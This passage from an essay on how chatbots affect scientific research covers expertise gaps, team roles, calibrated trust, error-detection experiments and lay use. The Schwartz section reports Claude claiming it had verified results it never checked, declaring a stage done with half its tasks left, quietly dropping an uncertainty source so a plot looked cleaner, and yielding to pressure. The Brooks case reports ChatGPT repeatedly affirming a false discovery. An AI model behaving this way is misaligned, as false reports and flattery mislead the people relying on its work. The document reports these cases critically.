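Experts also got more work out of each request. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Most of that difference reflects the kind of work experts do. After Anthropic adjusted for task, occupation and model, each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that makes about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with 2.4 times and more than five times before the adjustment.

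The sample also leaves out most people who cannot program. Someone who opens a coding agent has shown some confidence with software, and only a fifth of the social scientists in Anthropic's earlier survey used such agents every week. Anthropic cannot observe what happened after a session. If the biologist whose script did not account for the cages confirmed that it did what they wanted, the session would count as a verified success.

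### Who does what in a research team

If chatbots let people do work that used to need a specialist, the way teams divide their tasks should change. Bianchini and Coroama studied 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers and grouped the 14 standard roles in authors' contribution statements into six kinds of task. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team credited with writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, with ideas by 2.6, and with coordination by 1.4. These changes are small. In a team of ten, the fall for ideas amounts to about one fewer credit in every four papers.

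The pattern was different for data and coding, where chatbots should help non-programmers most. The share of authors doing this work was rising before 2022, then fell below that trend, and by 2025 was back at about its 2022 level. The statements therefore show no surge of new people taking up data work. Authors also did slightly fewer kinds of task each, although chatbots should have made them more versatile.

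Bianchini and Coroama explain this by separating how many people can do a task from how many a team needs. A chatbot may enable three members of a team to write the analysis script, but the team needs only one script. In their model, the output *Y* of a task depends on the number of people working on it, *n*, and on the capability that a language model adds, *C*. They assume that

∂²*Y* / ∂*n* ∂*C* < 0

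which means that each additional colleague contributes less as the model gets better. Since colleagues also take time to coordinate, the team assigns fewer of them to the task. A biologist who now writes the script alone would fit this account. So would a statistician who no longer needs a second programmer, and the contribution statements cannot distinguish between them.

The study also cannot prove that chatbots caused the changes. Bianchini and Coroama compared each year with 2022, adjusting for team size, field, experience and international collaboration, and then checked whether the years after 2022 departed from the straight-line trend of 2018 to 2021. Everyone could use ChatGPT from the same day, so there is no comparison group of teams without it. Any other change in that period, such as a shift in who submits to *PLOS ONE*, could produce the same pattern.

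The baseline is also weak because two of its four years fall in the COVID-19 pandemic, which Bianchini and Coroama consider disruptive enough to leave out of their simple before-and-after table. If the pandemic temporarily raised the number of people credited with each task, the trend line would be too steep, and part of the later fall would be a return to normal. Papers also take months to write and review, so many of those published in 2023 must describe work finished before ChatGPT existed.

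The best argument for Bianchini and Coroama's interpretation is that new teams changed, while teams in which exactly the same authors had published together before showed no clear departure from their earlier trend. A new journal rule would probably have affected both, whereas people who have worked together for years might well keep their habits when a new tool arrives. But established teams wrote only 14,983 of the papers, so a small change among them would be harder to detect. Bianchini and Coroama know of no other development that fits the size, timing and pattern of the changes, but they acknowledge that this is not proof.

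### Tasks that open and tasks that close

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl have tried to explain why AI might bring newcomers into some kinds of research and shut them out of others. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026), they model workers who use AI as a tool and keep their jobs. They apply the model to research in a chapter called *AI in Science*, which has the same title as Google's study of Gemini logs.

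AI opens a task to more people when it reduces the need for narrow technical skill. Their example is data analysis in the social sciences, where a researcher with general analytical ability can now do work that used to require a specialist. AI closes a task when it helps only people who already have rare skills. In theoretical physics, they argue, AI may mainly benefit those who can form a good hypothesis, and others may drop out of that part of the work. They wrote this in March 2026, and models have since become much better at advanced mathematics. That could open parts of theoretical work to more people or increase the advantage of those who know which problems to pose.

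Opening a task to more people does not necessarily speed up research, because they may crowd into it and leave other tasks understaffed. Agrawal and colleagues measure this with a geometric mean. Suppose a field has twenty people and two tasks, analysing data and running experiments. With ten people on each, the geometric mean is √(10 × 10) = 10. If analysis becomes easier and draws eighteen people, leaving two to run experiments, the mean drops to √(18 × 2) = 6. In their model, productivity falls as this number falls. They suggest that AI design tools in biology may push people towards testing, and they cite evidence that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold to check and interpret its predictions.

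They also consider the case in which using AI is a skill. Each improvement in AI then raises the pay of people who have the skill relative to those who do not. If more people learn it, research gains more from AI and the pay gap widens less. A chat interface should make the skill easier to learn, since asking for an analysis takes no special training, but it helps less with learning to notice bad answers.

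The chapter gives examples of opened and closed tasks but does not count either kind. Agrawal and colleagues say that a count would require data on how scientists work over several years. The *PLOS ONE* study comes closest, but it records who did a task, so it cannot show who had become able to do it.

A chatbot can also make only part of a task accessible. Anyone who can type the question can now compare two groups of mice, but knowing that the analysis must account for which mice share a cage still takes some training in statistics, unless the chatbot's answer includes this.

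### Wider access or a bigger lead for the skilled

The first argument for wider access is that much research time goes into work that has little to do with scientific insight. Leskovec told Stanford University that the obstacle in biomedicine "is not intelligence or ideas; it is mechanics". Merging 458 spreadsheets is mechanical work, and a small laboratory without a programmer might never have done it. The results for cloning protocols and for people outside software suggest that AI can bring less experienced people close to specialist level on some tasks. The growth in research on neglected proteins shows that scientists will take up new questions when a technical obstacle disappears.

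A good deal of evidence also indicates that the benefits go to people who already have skills. Novices in Anthropic's study failed more often and gave up sooner. O'Brien describes earlier research in which a tool for explaining generated code helped professional programmers more than students, even though students presumably needed the explanations more. Free accounts with the best models go mainly to people with university posts. Agrawal and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which natural scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers and received 4.8 times as many citations as those who did not. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so those ratios do not measure AI's effect, but they do suggest that the people with AI tools were often already ahead.

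These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different skills. Being able to write code matters much less than it did, but knowing the subject matters as much as before. The people who gain most are probably those who understand their problem well and lacked only the programming skills, such as the nutrition scientist with the glucose data. People who lack both can now get a result too, but they are much less able to judge how good it is.

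Most of the gap in Anthropic's data disappears by the intermediate level, which is encouraging. If that reflects what users know, a biologist might need only enough statistics to ask about cages, far less than a statistician needs. But Anthropic compared different people and did not follow novices as they learned, so nobody yet knows how much a short course would help.

Over a longer period, chatbots may also affect how people acquire this knowledge. Bianchini and Coroama worry that early-career researchers will lose the experiences that develop scientists' judgement. A doctoral student who spends a month cleaning data learns which readings look wrong, while one who receives a clean dataset after 40 minutes may not, though they have more time for other things. However, some of O'Brien's interviewees used chatbots to work in programming languages that a new laboratory or a collaborator required,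 and may have learned some of the language as they went. The effect probably depends on whether people use the time they save to understand the result.

The effect on the colleague who used to do the statistics depends on what remains of the job. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that automating some of a worker's tasks can raise or lower the value of the remaining work, depending on whether it needs more expertise or less. A statistician who stops writing routine scripts can spend the time on designing experiments, where the question about cages arises before any mice are bought. A research assistant whose main skill was writing those scripts is in a weaker position, because the biologist can now get them from a chatbot.

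## When trust in an output is justified

Reliance means acting on an output, for example by putting a chatbot's result into a paper. The output can be right or wrong and the user can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. If the biologist with the forty mice accepts a correct comparison of the two groups, the chatbot saves them some work. If they accept the script that ignores the cages, a false finding goes into the paper. If they reject a correct analysis, perhaps because the answer surprised them, they lose a good result. Or they may reject the faulty script, which is the purpose of checking.

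Reliance is well calibrated when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Having about the right amount of trust overall is not enough. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a user who knows this rejects 10 of every 100 answers at random, on average nine of the rejected answers will be right and only one will be wrong. To do better, the user needs some way of telling which answers are wrong.

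### How many errors get through

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A tool is right 90% of the time, so 100 results include ten wrong ones. A user who catches 70% of errors lets three wrong results through, and one who catches 10% lets through nine. In general, if the tool is right a share *a* of the time and the user catches a share *c* of its errors, the share of results that are wrong and accepted is

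(1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

| Wrong results accepted, per 100 | User catches 70% of errors | User catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right 90% of the time | 3 | 9 |
| Tool right 98% of the time | 0.6 | 1.8 |

People using a more accurate tool can accept fewer errors even if they check its output less carefully. If a tool is 90% accurate and the user catches 70% of its errors, three wrong results in 100 get through. At 98% accuracy, only two get through even if the user checks nothing. But at 95% accuracy, a user who catches only 10% of errors lets through 4.5 per 100, and would need to catch at least 40% to do no worse than with the 90% accurate tool.

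People have some reason to check less as tools improve, because each check is less likely to find an error. A user who catches 70% of errors has to check about 14 results to catch one error at 90% accuracy, and about 71 at 98%. False alarms also make up a larger share of the results they reject. If the same user wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, then at 98% accuracy they reject about five correct results and 1.4 wrong ones per 100 checked.

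The gain from a better tool can still disappear. A careless user who runs five times as many analyses with the 98% tool ends up with nine wrong results, as many as before. Developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder to find, and the user may catch a smaller share of them even when checking just as carefully. A tool that is right 98% of the time overall could also do much worse on some kinds of data, such as data from animals that share cages.

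### Relying on a tool without checking it

People may have good reason to rely on results they cannot check, and most scientists depend on colleagues whose work they could not check themselves. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argued that AI undermines this reliance. On the usual philosophical account, researchers can depend on each other because of trust, which makes sense only towards someone who can be held accountable. Nobody can hold an AI system accountable, and its inner workings are too opaque for any researcher to vouch for it.

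Scientists rely on AlphaFold 2's predictions without knowing how the model produces them. Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that they are right to, because careful tests have shown how reliable it is for a given purpose. They need to trust only the researchers who tested it, who can be held accountable.

To apply Ortmann's condition, a non-specialist can ask whether competent people have tested the tool on tasks like this one. AlphaFold easily meets the condition. A chatbot that analyses a spreadsheet meets it less well, because every user brings different data and phrases the request differently. The best agent got nearly half of the BixBench questions wrong, and even if it had scored much better, the biologist would not know whether the mouse question resembles the ones in that test.

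Even when a tool is well tested, users must still decide how much weight to give its answers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should add a reliable AI's output to their own reasons rather than let it replace them, partly because AI systems give few signs when they fail. The biologist, for example, knows how the mice lived, and that knowledge should count against an analysis that ignores it. This advice is sensible, but it helps newcomers to a field least, even though they need the most help, because they have few reasons of their own to add.

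### How often non-experts catch errors

Several recent experiments give an idea of how often people realistically catch a chatbot's errors. *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

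When people consulted the chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points above the baseline if it was right and 15 points below if it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Based on those figures, consulting a chatbot improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 38% of the time.

The users were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment with 359 participants, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time, Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports. They were nearly three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they still caught only about one error in five. If a tool is right 90% of the time, users who catch errors at that rate would accept about eight wrong results in every 100.

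Incentives and immediate feedback can help people reject wrong advice. In a further experiment with 450 people, half earned a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% without the bonus and feedback (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the design). Scientists usually have more at stake than 20 cents, but they rarely get immediate feedback.

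In a separate study, researchers deliberately gave people a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that usually got the quiz questions wrong. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Their willingness to admit they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Payment raised accuracy only to 16%. Better chatbots would have done less damage, but the fall in willingness to admit not knowing is worrying at any level of accuracy.

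Scientists doing research know their subject and can take more time than people answering puzzles or quiz questions. But checking an analysis of data from mice takes knowledge that many users lack, while anyone can check a puzzle answer such as the price of a ball in a few seconds.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied a situation closer to the biologist's. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI model had written and run code for eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data for a hypothetical TV company, and the participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results of each. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants who were best at finding errors earned a $6 bonus on top of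 $8. Virk and Liu had made sure that each account described the code faithfully.

Participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but most flaws were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some of the serious ones. They were better at spotting a wrong step than at noticing that a step was missing, and they did not always use what they knew. For example, most of these marketing professionals did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays.

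In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu tried to make the flaws easier to see. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey had noticed this. In the second, eight of nine noticed it when the account was set out in clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also came with alternative methods, possibly because the extra technical detail distracted them. But on half of the tasks, the alternatives helped people find more flaws.

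The samples are tiny and the model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. It is better evidence about the readers, who missed a lot even though they were warned and paid. Virk and Liu did not give the same accounts to data scientists, so it is unclear how much better data scientists would have done.

People also misjudge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, that used reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Access to a language model raised scores by about three points, but participants still overestimated their scores by about four. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, but this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared when participants had AI.

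Researchers who program show a similar pattern. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 researchers' written accounts of one task done with AI and how they had judged the result. The accounts date from the summer of 2025, and nearly all came from the United States. About 53% said that they had run the code, 19% had read it, 3% had used automated tests and 2% had asked another person to review it. Their confidence in their judgement was not reliably related to how they had checked the result or how many kinds of check they reported. They were more confident if they rated the tool highly or thought they could have done the task without AI.

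Researchers were most confident judging charts. One called a visualisation "literally visually validated", and another said they would probably accept a plot immediately. Relying on a visual check is reasonable for the colour of the bars, but not for the statistics behind them.

### The errors that are hardest to see

In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz (2026), a Harvard physicist who specialises in quantum field theory, describes in detail how he found errors in AI work. For two weeks in December 2025 he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations fail at one point in the distribution that describes the spray's shape, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself.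 He limited himself to typing instructions and never edited a file.

After three days he had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, but he found errors when he read it. Claude Opus 4.5 is now an old model, so its error rate is out of date, but the account shows what kinds of error a first look can miss.

The paper's central formula, from which everything else followed, was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that the formula was the problem, but Claude fixed it after a short instruction.

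Virk and Liu's study included a simpler case. The model was asked to explain sales growth that lasted several weeks, but it measured how each week's sales related to marketing in the same week. Even if the arithmetic was correct, the model answered a different question.

Schwartz asked for a plot whose uncertainty band combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one source, judging that it made the band too wide, and then smoothed the curve. The plot looked excellent, but only someone who knew what the band should contain could see that it was misleading.

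Such choices are common when merging data. If a script joins a table of forty mice to a table of four weekly weighings for each, the result has 160 rows. A test that treats every row as a separate mouse will make the result look far more certain than it is. The code still runs without errors, and *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) cautions that successful execution does not show that the joins and totals match the intended analysis. About a third of the debugging accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected mentioned no check except running the code.

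**An overbroad summary** keeps a finding but drops its conditions, for example by turning a result in one strain of male mice into a general claim about a drug. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training neural networks, describes how its researchers tried to prevent this. AI wrote all of the paper except one section, in which the researchers explain that they told their AI system to weaken or remove claims that rested only on small experiments, incomplete evidence or theory with unproved conditions. They also asked outside readers to check the abstract, which may be all a non-specialist reads, for claims that still went beyond the evidence.

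In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up in a brief. Tools that search for sources make it easier to avoid invented ones, but a chatbot may still attribute something to a real document that isn't in it. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify the formulas in the draft, it produced documents that relied on coefficients the draft did not contain. He advises checking the authors, titles and journals in a bibliography one by one. Anyone can do that, but judging whether a paper supports the claim may take training.

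**A confident tone.** Claude wrote that it had "verified" results it had not checked. It tended to stop looking once it had found one error, and for a while it reported no further problems although serious ones remained. If Schwartz pressed it long enough, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified. This is a particular problem for non-specialists, because objecting is the easiest check they have, and a chatbot that changes its answer may only be giving in to pressure. The same readiness to agree can persuade lay people that they have made a breakthrough.

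Schwartz caught some errors without needing physics. Early on, Claude said it had finished a stage after completing seven of its 14 tasks, which anyone who counted them would have noticed. Asking "Did you honestly check everything?" also takes no training, and it often exposed errors. But he did need physics to catch the wrong formula, the doctored uncertainty band, and a missing piece of a standard procedure that Claude, GPT and Gemini all overlooked when he had them check the same calculations. A persistent non-specialist working alone would probably have ended up with a tidier draft built on the wrong formula.

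The supervision was still worth it. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, so finishing in two weeks was six to eleven times as fast. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account, but the account includes many embarrassing details, which make it more useful than most company case studies.

### Messeri and Crockett's argument

Even accurate outputs can mislead people about how much they understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024). Other writers on the subject still start from their argument, though some of its steps are stronger than others.

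Scientists are short of time and attention and worry about their own bias, so they want tools that could overcome these limits. Messeri and Crockett found four such hopes for AI in the scientific literature. It would digest published research, stand in for data that are hard to collect (including human participants), analyse datasets too complex for people, and judge papers impartially. These hopes come from journal articles, but usage logs suggest that at least two of them, reading and data analysis, are already among the most common uses of chatbots.

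Messeri and Crockett argue that because scientists want these things, they will trust AI as they trust a knowledgeable colleague. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective, were difficult or came with a heavy workload, all of which describe research. Ortmann would reply that such trust is sometimes deserved, as with AlphaFold. Trust also varies with experience. In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected, researchers with less than about four years of programming experience rated the tool's ability to do the task above their own, while those with more rated themselves higher. This fits Messeri and Crockett's warning that people are especially likely to trust AI outside their own field, where they are least able to judge it.

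People who depend on other people's knowledge tend to mistake it for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about it. Other studies found the same overestimation in people who had searched the internet and in students who had answered test questions with AI. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a scientist who can predict something believes they can explain it.

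A more recent experiment supports this step. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found that students who used an ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least of any group. Students who got guided hints instead of complete answers learned the most. Messeri and Crockett doubt that better technology alone can remove such illusions, but this result suggests that interface design makes a real difference, at least for students who are trying to learn.

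Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that one kind of understanding consists of skills people have worked to acquire, and that AI increases this understanding when people use it to build their skills. By this standard, a biologist gains understanding by learning from a chatbot why cages matter, but not by only copying the p-value. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* replies to a different essay on illusions in science, but its objection also applies here. It argues that talk of illusions mistakes the limits of individual scientists for failures of science, which spreads understanding across many people. That works only if someone in the group understands the step in question, and there may be no such person if a whole team leaves its statistics to a chatbot.

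Messeri and Crockett also describe a risk to science as a whole. Research that suits AI tools is quicker and cheaper to do, so it will multiply and crowd out other questions, methods and points of view. They call this a scientific monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop. Online studies had a similar effect in the social sciences, where researchers began to use more questionnaires and observe less behaviour because questionnaires are easy to put online.

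*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) tested this step with a computer simulation. Each simulated research team had a strategy made up of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision could depend on others. Teams could change a decision themselves, copy a more successful neighbour or ask an AI, which advised on only some of the decisions. When the AI gave everyone the same advice, it helped only if the problem split neatly into parts and teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team helped in a much wider range of conditions.

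The simulation supports the worry about uniform tools but not the idea that AI must narrow science. A chatbot is somewhere between the two designs, because its answer depends on the request, but biologists with similar spreadsheets will often make similar requests. The model also leaves out the problem that Messeri and Crockett care about most, which is that researchers may accept a faulty analysis and think they have made progress. The simulated teams always know how good their current strategy is.

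The last step in the argument is that scientists will not notice the narrowing. Surrounded by new findings, they will mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all possible hypotheses, and they will treat AI as neutral although it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data. Science could then produce more and understand less. This is the least tested part of the argument. Scientists in Google's survey reported a tilt towards safer questions, so some of them had noticed. A proper test would ask researchers how wide a range of questions their field covers and compare their answers with what the field publishes, before and after AI became common.

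Messeri and Crockett see little risk to the individual in using AI for routine tasks such as composing emails, or for code that the user could have written with enough time. Limiting trust to these cases would exclude most of what chatbots offer people who cannot program. The evidence better fits a looser rule, that trust is justified when the user knows enough to reject a bad result. The nutrition scientist who objects to Biomni's way of finding meals meets this standard despite being unable to write the code, but the biologist who has never heard of the cage problem does not, however clearly the chatbot explains its script.

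### Human experts make mistakes too

Schwartz noted that he would also have had to check everything in a graduate student's first project. O'Brien and colleagues point to errors in hand-written code that forced retractions in healthcare and public policy. They also cite a 2014 survey of 417 researchers at British universities. Of these, 56% wrote software themselves, and one in five of that group had never been trained to do it. Without a chatbot, the biologist might not have found a statistician, and might have run the same faulty t-test in a spreadsheet or never analysed the data.

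Even if AI makes errors at the same rate as people, its errors may still do more harm because they come with fewer warning signs. A beginner's analysis often has clumsy code and odd charts, which prompt a supervisor to look closer. With AI, a novice's work can look like an expert's. Schwartz remarked that no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. A popular model may also repeat the same error in many laboratories, which makes the error more damaging until somebody finds it but easier to correct afterwards.

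None of the experiments on puzzles and sales data compares AI-assisted novices with specialists working by hand, so they cannot show whether chatbots make research more or less reliable. A randomised trial could test this. Researchers would create datasets whose true answers they know, some with traps such as animals that share a cage or duplicated rows, and give them to four groups: non-specialists working as they normally would, non-specialists with a chatbot, statisticians writing their own code, and statisticians with a chatbot. Assessors who did not know which group had produced each result would count the errors that changed a conclusion. Other scientists would then review the same results to see how many of those errors they catch.

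The trial should also count the analyses that people gave up on, since a chatbot that turns ten abandoned projects into nine good results and one bad one has probably helped. If non-specialists made fewer serious errors with a chatbot than without one, and reviewers caught those errors about as often, non-specialists would be justified in relying on it even if statisticians did better. If reviewers caught a much smaller share of the errors, they would be missing mistakes they used to find because the output looks polished. The researchers would have to repeat the trial with new datasets as models improve, because the error rate and the amount of checking will both change.

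## Lay people doing science with a chatbot

Lay people, who have neither research training in a field nor a research post, can use a chatbot to ask about science, attempt a practical task or claim a new result. A wrong answer about vaccines mainly harms the person who asked, and a failed experiment wastes the experimenter's time. A false claim of a discovery also takes up the time of the experts who have to read it.

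### Asking about science

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of adults in seven wealthy countries who regularly used ChatGPT and also searched for science information with it rose from 9% to 19%. For *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search*, Greussing, Guenther and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,320 people in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in July and August 2023, and 4,449 new respondents a year later.

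Most of that growth came from ChatGPT gaining users, rather than from users becoming more likely to ask about science. The number of regular users at least doubled in every country, while the proportion of them who asked about science fell in Taiwan, the United States and Australia. In 2024 that proportion ranged from 49% in Australia to 78% in Taiwan. These national figures come from small groups of users, and the German figure of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 62%.

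People who asked ChatGPT about science were younger than average. They trusted AI more than non-users did, knew more about how it works, and came across science news more often. So in 2024, ChatGPT was mostly an extra source for people who already followed science. Some of them may have worked in science, since the survey did not exclude scientists.

The survey included three true-or-false statements about the quality of information from AI systems. Among people who searched for science with ChatGPT, those in Taiwan got 1.2 right on average and those in Denmark 2.3. Guessing would have averaged 1.5, although respondents could also choose "I don't know". Among these users, trust in AI was highest in Taiwan, at 4.0 out of 5, and lowest in Denmark, at 3.2. Two countries are too few to show that knowing a chatbot's limits makes people more careful, but the high trust in Taiwan did not come from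 knowing those limits.

Users rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT's science answers at 4.0 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who could recognise a wrong answer would often not have needed to ask. ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users since both surveys were done, so the share of adults who ask it about science is probably well above 19% now.

### Attempting laboratory work

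Practical science also takes manual skill, and a chatbot can only describe what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the description helps. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots could give novices laboratory skills that some people might misuse, but their trial is also the best evidence on how much a chatbot helps beginners with lab work.

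Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, gave them four hours of training in using chatbots, and then assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their computers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. The people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

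The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The chatbot group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was 69% against 55%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the chatbot group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor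 of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with chatbots came to think less of the chatbots' help, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. In the reasoning tests described earlier, people with AI overestimated how well they had done. Laboratory work may correct this overconfidence faster, because it is usually clear when an experiment has failed.

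The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its result is no longer a good estimate of what a chatbot adds, because the models available in December 2026 are far more capable. Anyone who cites it as evidence that AI does not help novices in a laboratory should give the date. A current model would probably be better at choosing a method and working out what went wrong. It would help less with the manual work, which people still have to practise. The participants were not typical lay people, since 81% were undergraduates and half studied subjects related to biology. Measuring how much has changed would require repeating the trial with current models.

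### An amateur and Erdős problem 1196

Mathematics suits amateurs better, because it needs no equipment and the problems are public. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions, and a website lists them with what mathematicians know about each. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old in south-west England who had not been to university, pasted number 1196 into ChatGPT. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes him as saying "I didn't know what the problem was". ChatGPT returned a solution that looked correct to him and was in fact correct.

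The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form one. Erdős gave each such set *A* a score:

*f*(*A*) = Σ 1 / (*a* × ln *a*), summed over every number *a* in the set

The set 2, 3, 5 scores 0.72 + 0.30 + 0.12, or about 1.15, and the set of all prime numbers scores about 1.64. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher than the primes. Larger numbers score less, so the maximum falls if a set may contain only numbers above some threshold. Erdős guessed that the maximum approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Lichtman had also tried to prove this but got stuck.

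*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that people who had tried the problem began by translating it into the language of probability. ChatGPT left it in its original form and used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but nobody had applied to this kind of question. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that earlier attempts had collectively taken "a slight wrong turn at move one". Price may have benefited from not knowing about those attempts, since he gave ChatGPT no hint to follow them.

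Price could not judge the result himself. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was unusual and alerted specialists. Lichtman found the raw proof "actually quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then wrote a shorter version that brought out the main idea. Barreto also had the proof translated into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This settled whether the proof was correct without anyone having to trust ChatGPT, Price or Barreto.

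Before Price solved problem 1196 with a single prompt, he and Barreto had been giving Erdős problems to a free version of ChatGPT since late 2025. An AI researcher then bought each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Price has no university post, so OpenAI's free academic accounts would not have covered him. He wrote on the website's forum that problem 1196 took one request and about 80 minutes, while another problem had taken more than 20 further requests and 15 to 20 hours of the model's time. Several of the pair's earlier solutions had used techniques already in the literature.

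Publicized successes are also weak evidence of how often chatbots succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that people announce solutions but not failures, and rarely disclose how many attempts they made or how much a skilled user helped. To measure the success rate, they selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to work without human help and prove their answers in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

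That rate probably understates what an amateur could achieve on the rest of the list. Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems for their interest and difficulty, and people like Price had already solved the easier ones. Newer models should also score higher. But an amateur who gets a convincing proof of a famous open problem should still start by assuming it is wrong.

Amateurs also face stronger competition than they did in April. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two later sets of results from OpenAI models that the public could not use. The first, in May, disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances. The second, on 1 August, included ten advances, among them solutions to three more Erdős problems. A company can work through the whole list with a better model before releasing the model. Price had the advantage of trying a problem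 that professionals with the same subscription had left alone, and that advantage shrinks as more people and companies do the same.

### How a false discovery takes hold

Most amateurs with a theory have no one like Barreto to send it to. In August 2025 Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one such case in *The New York Times*. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, he became convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics with enormous practical uses. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT's replies kept reassuring him. Brooks gave up the belief after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, whose reply put the chance that it was true close to zero.

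Brooks sensibly asked for a second opinion repeatedly, but he asked the same chatbot in the same conversation. Each reply that accepted a shaky premise became part of the input for the next reply, which was then more likely to accept it too.

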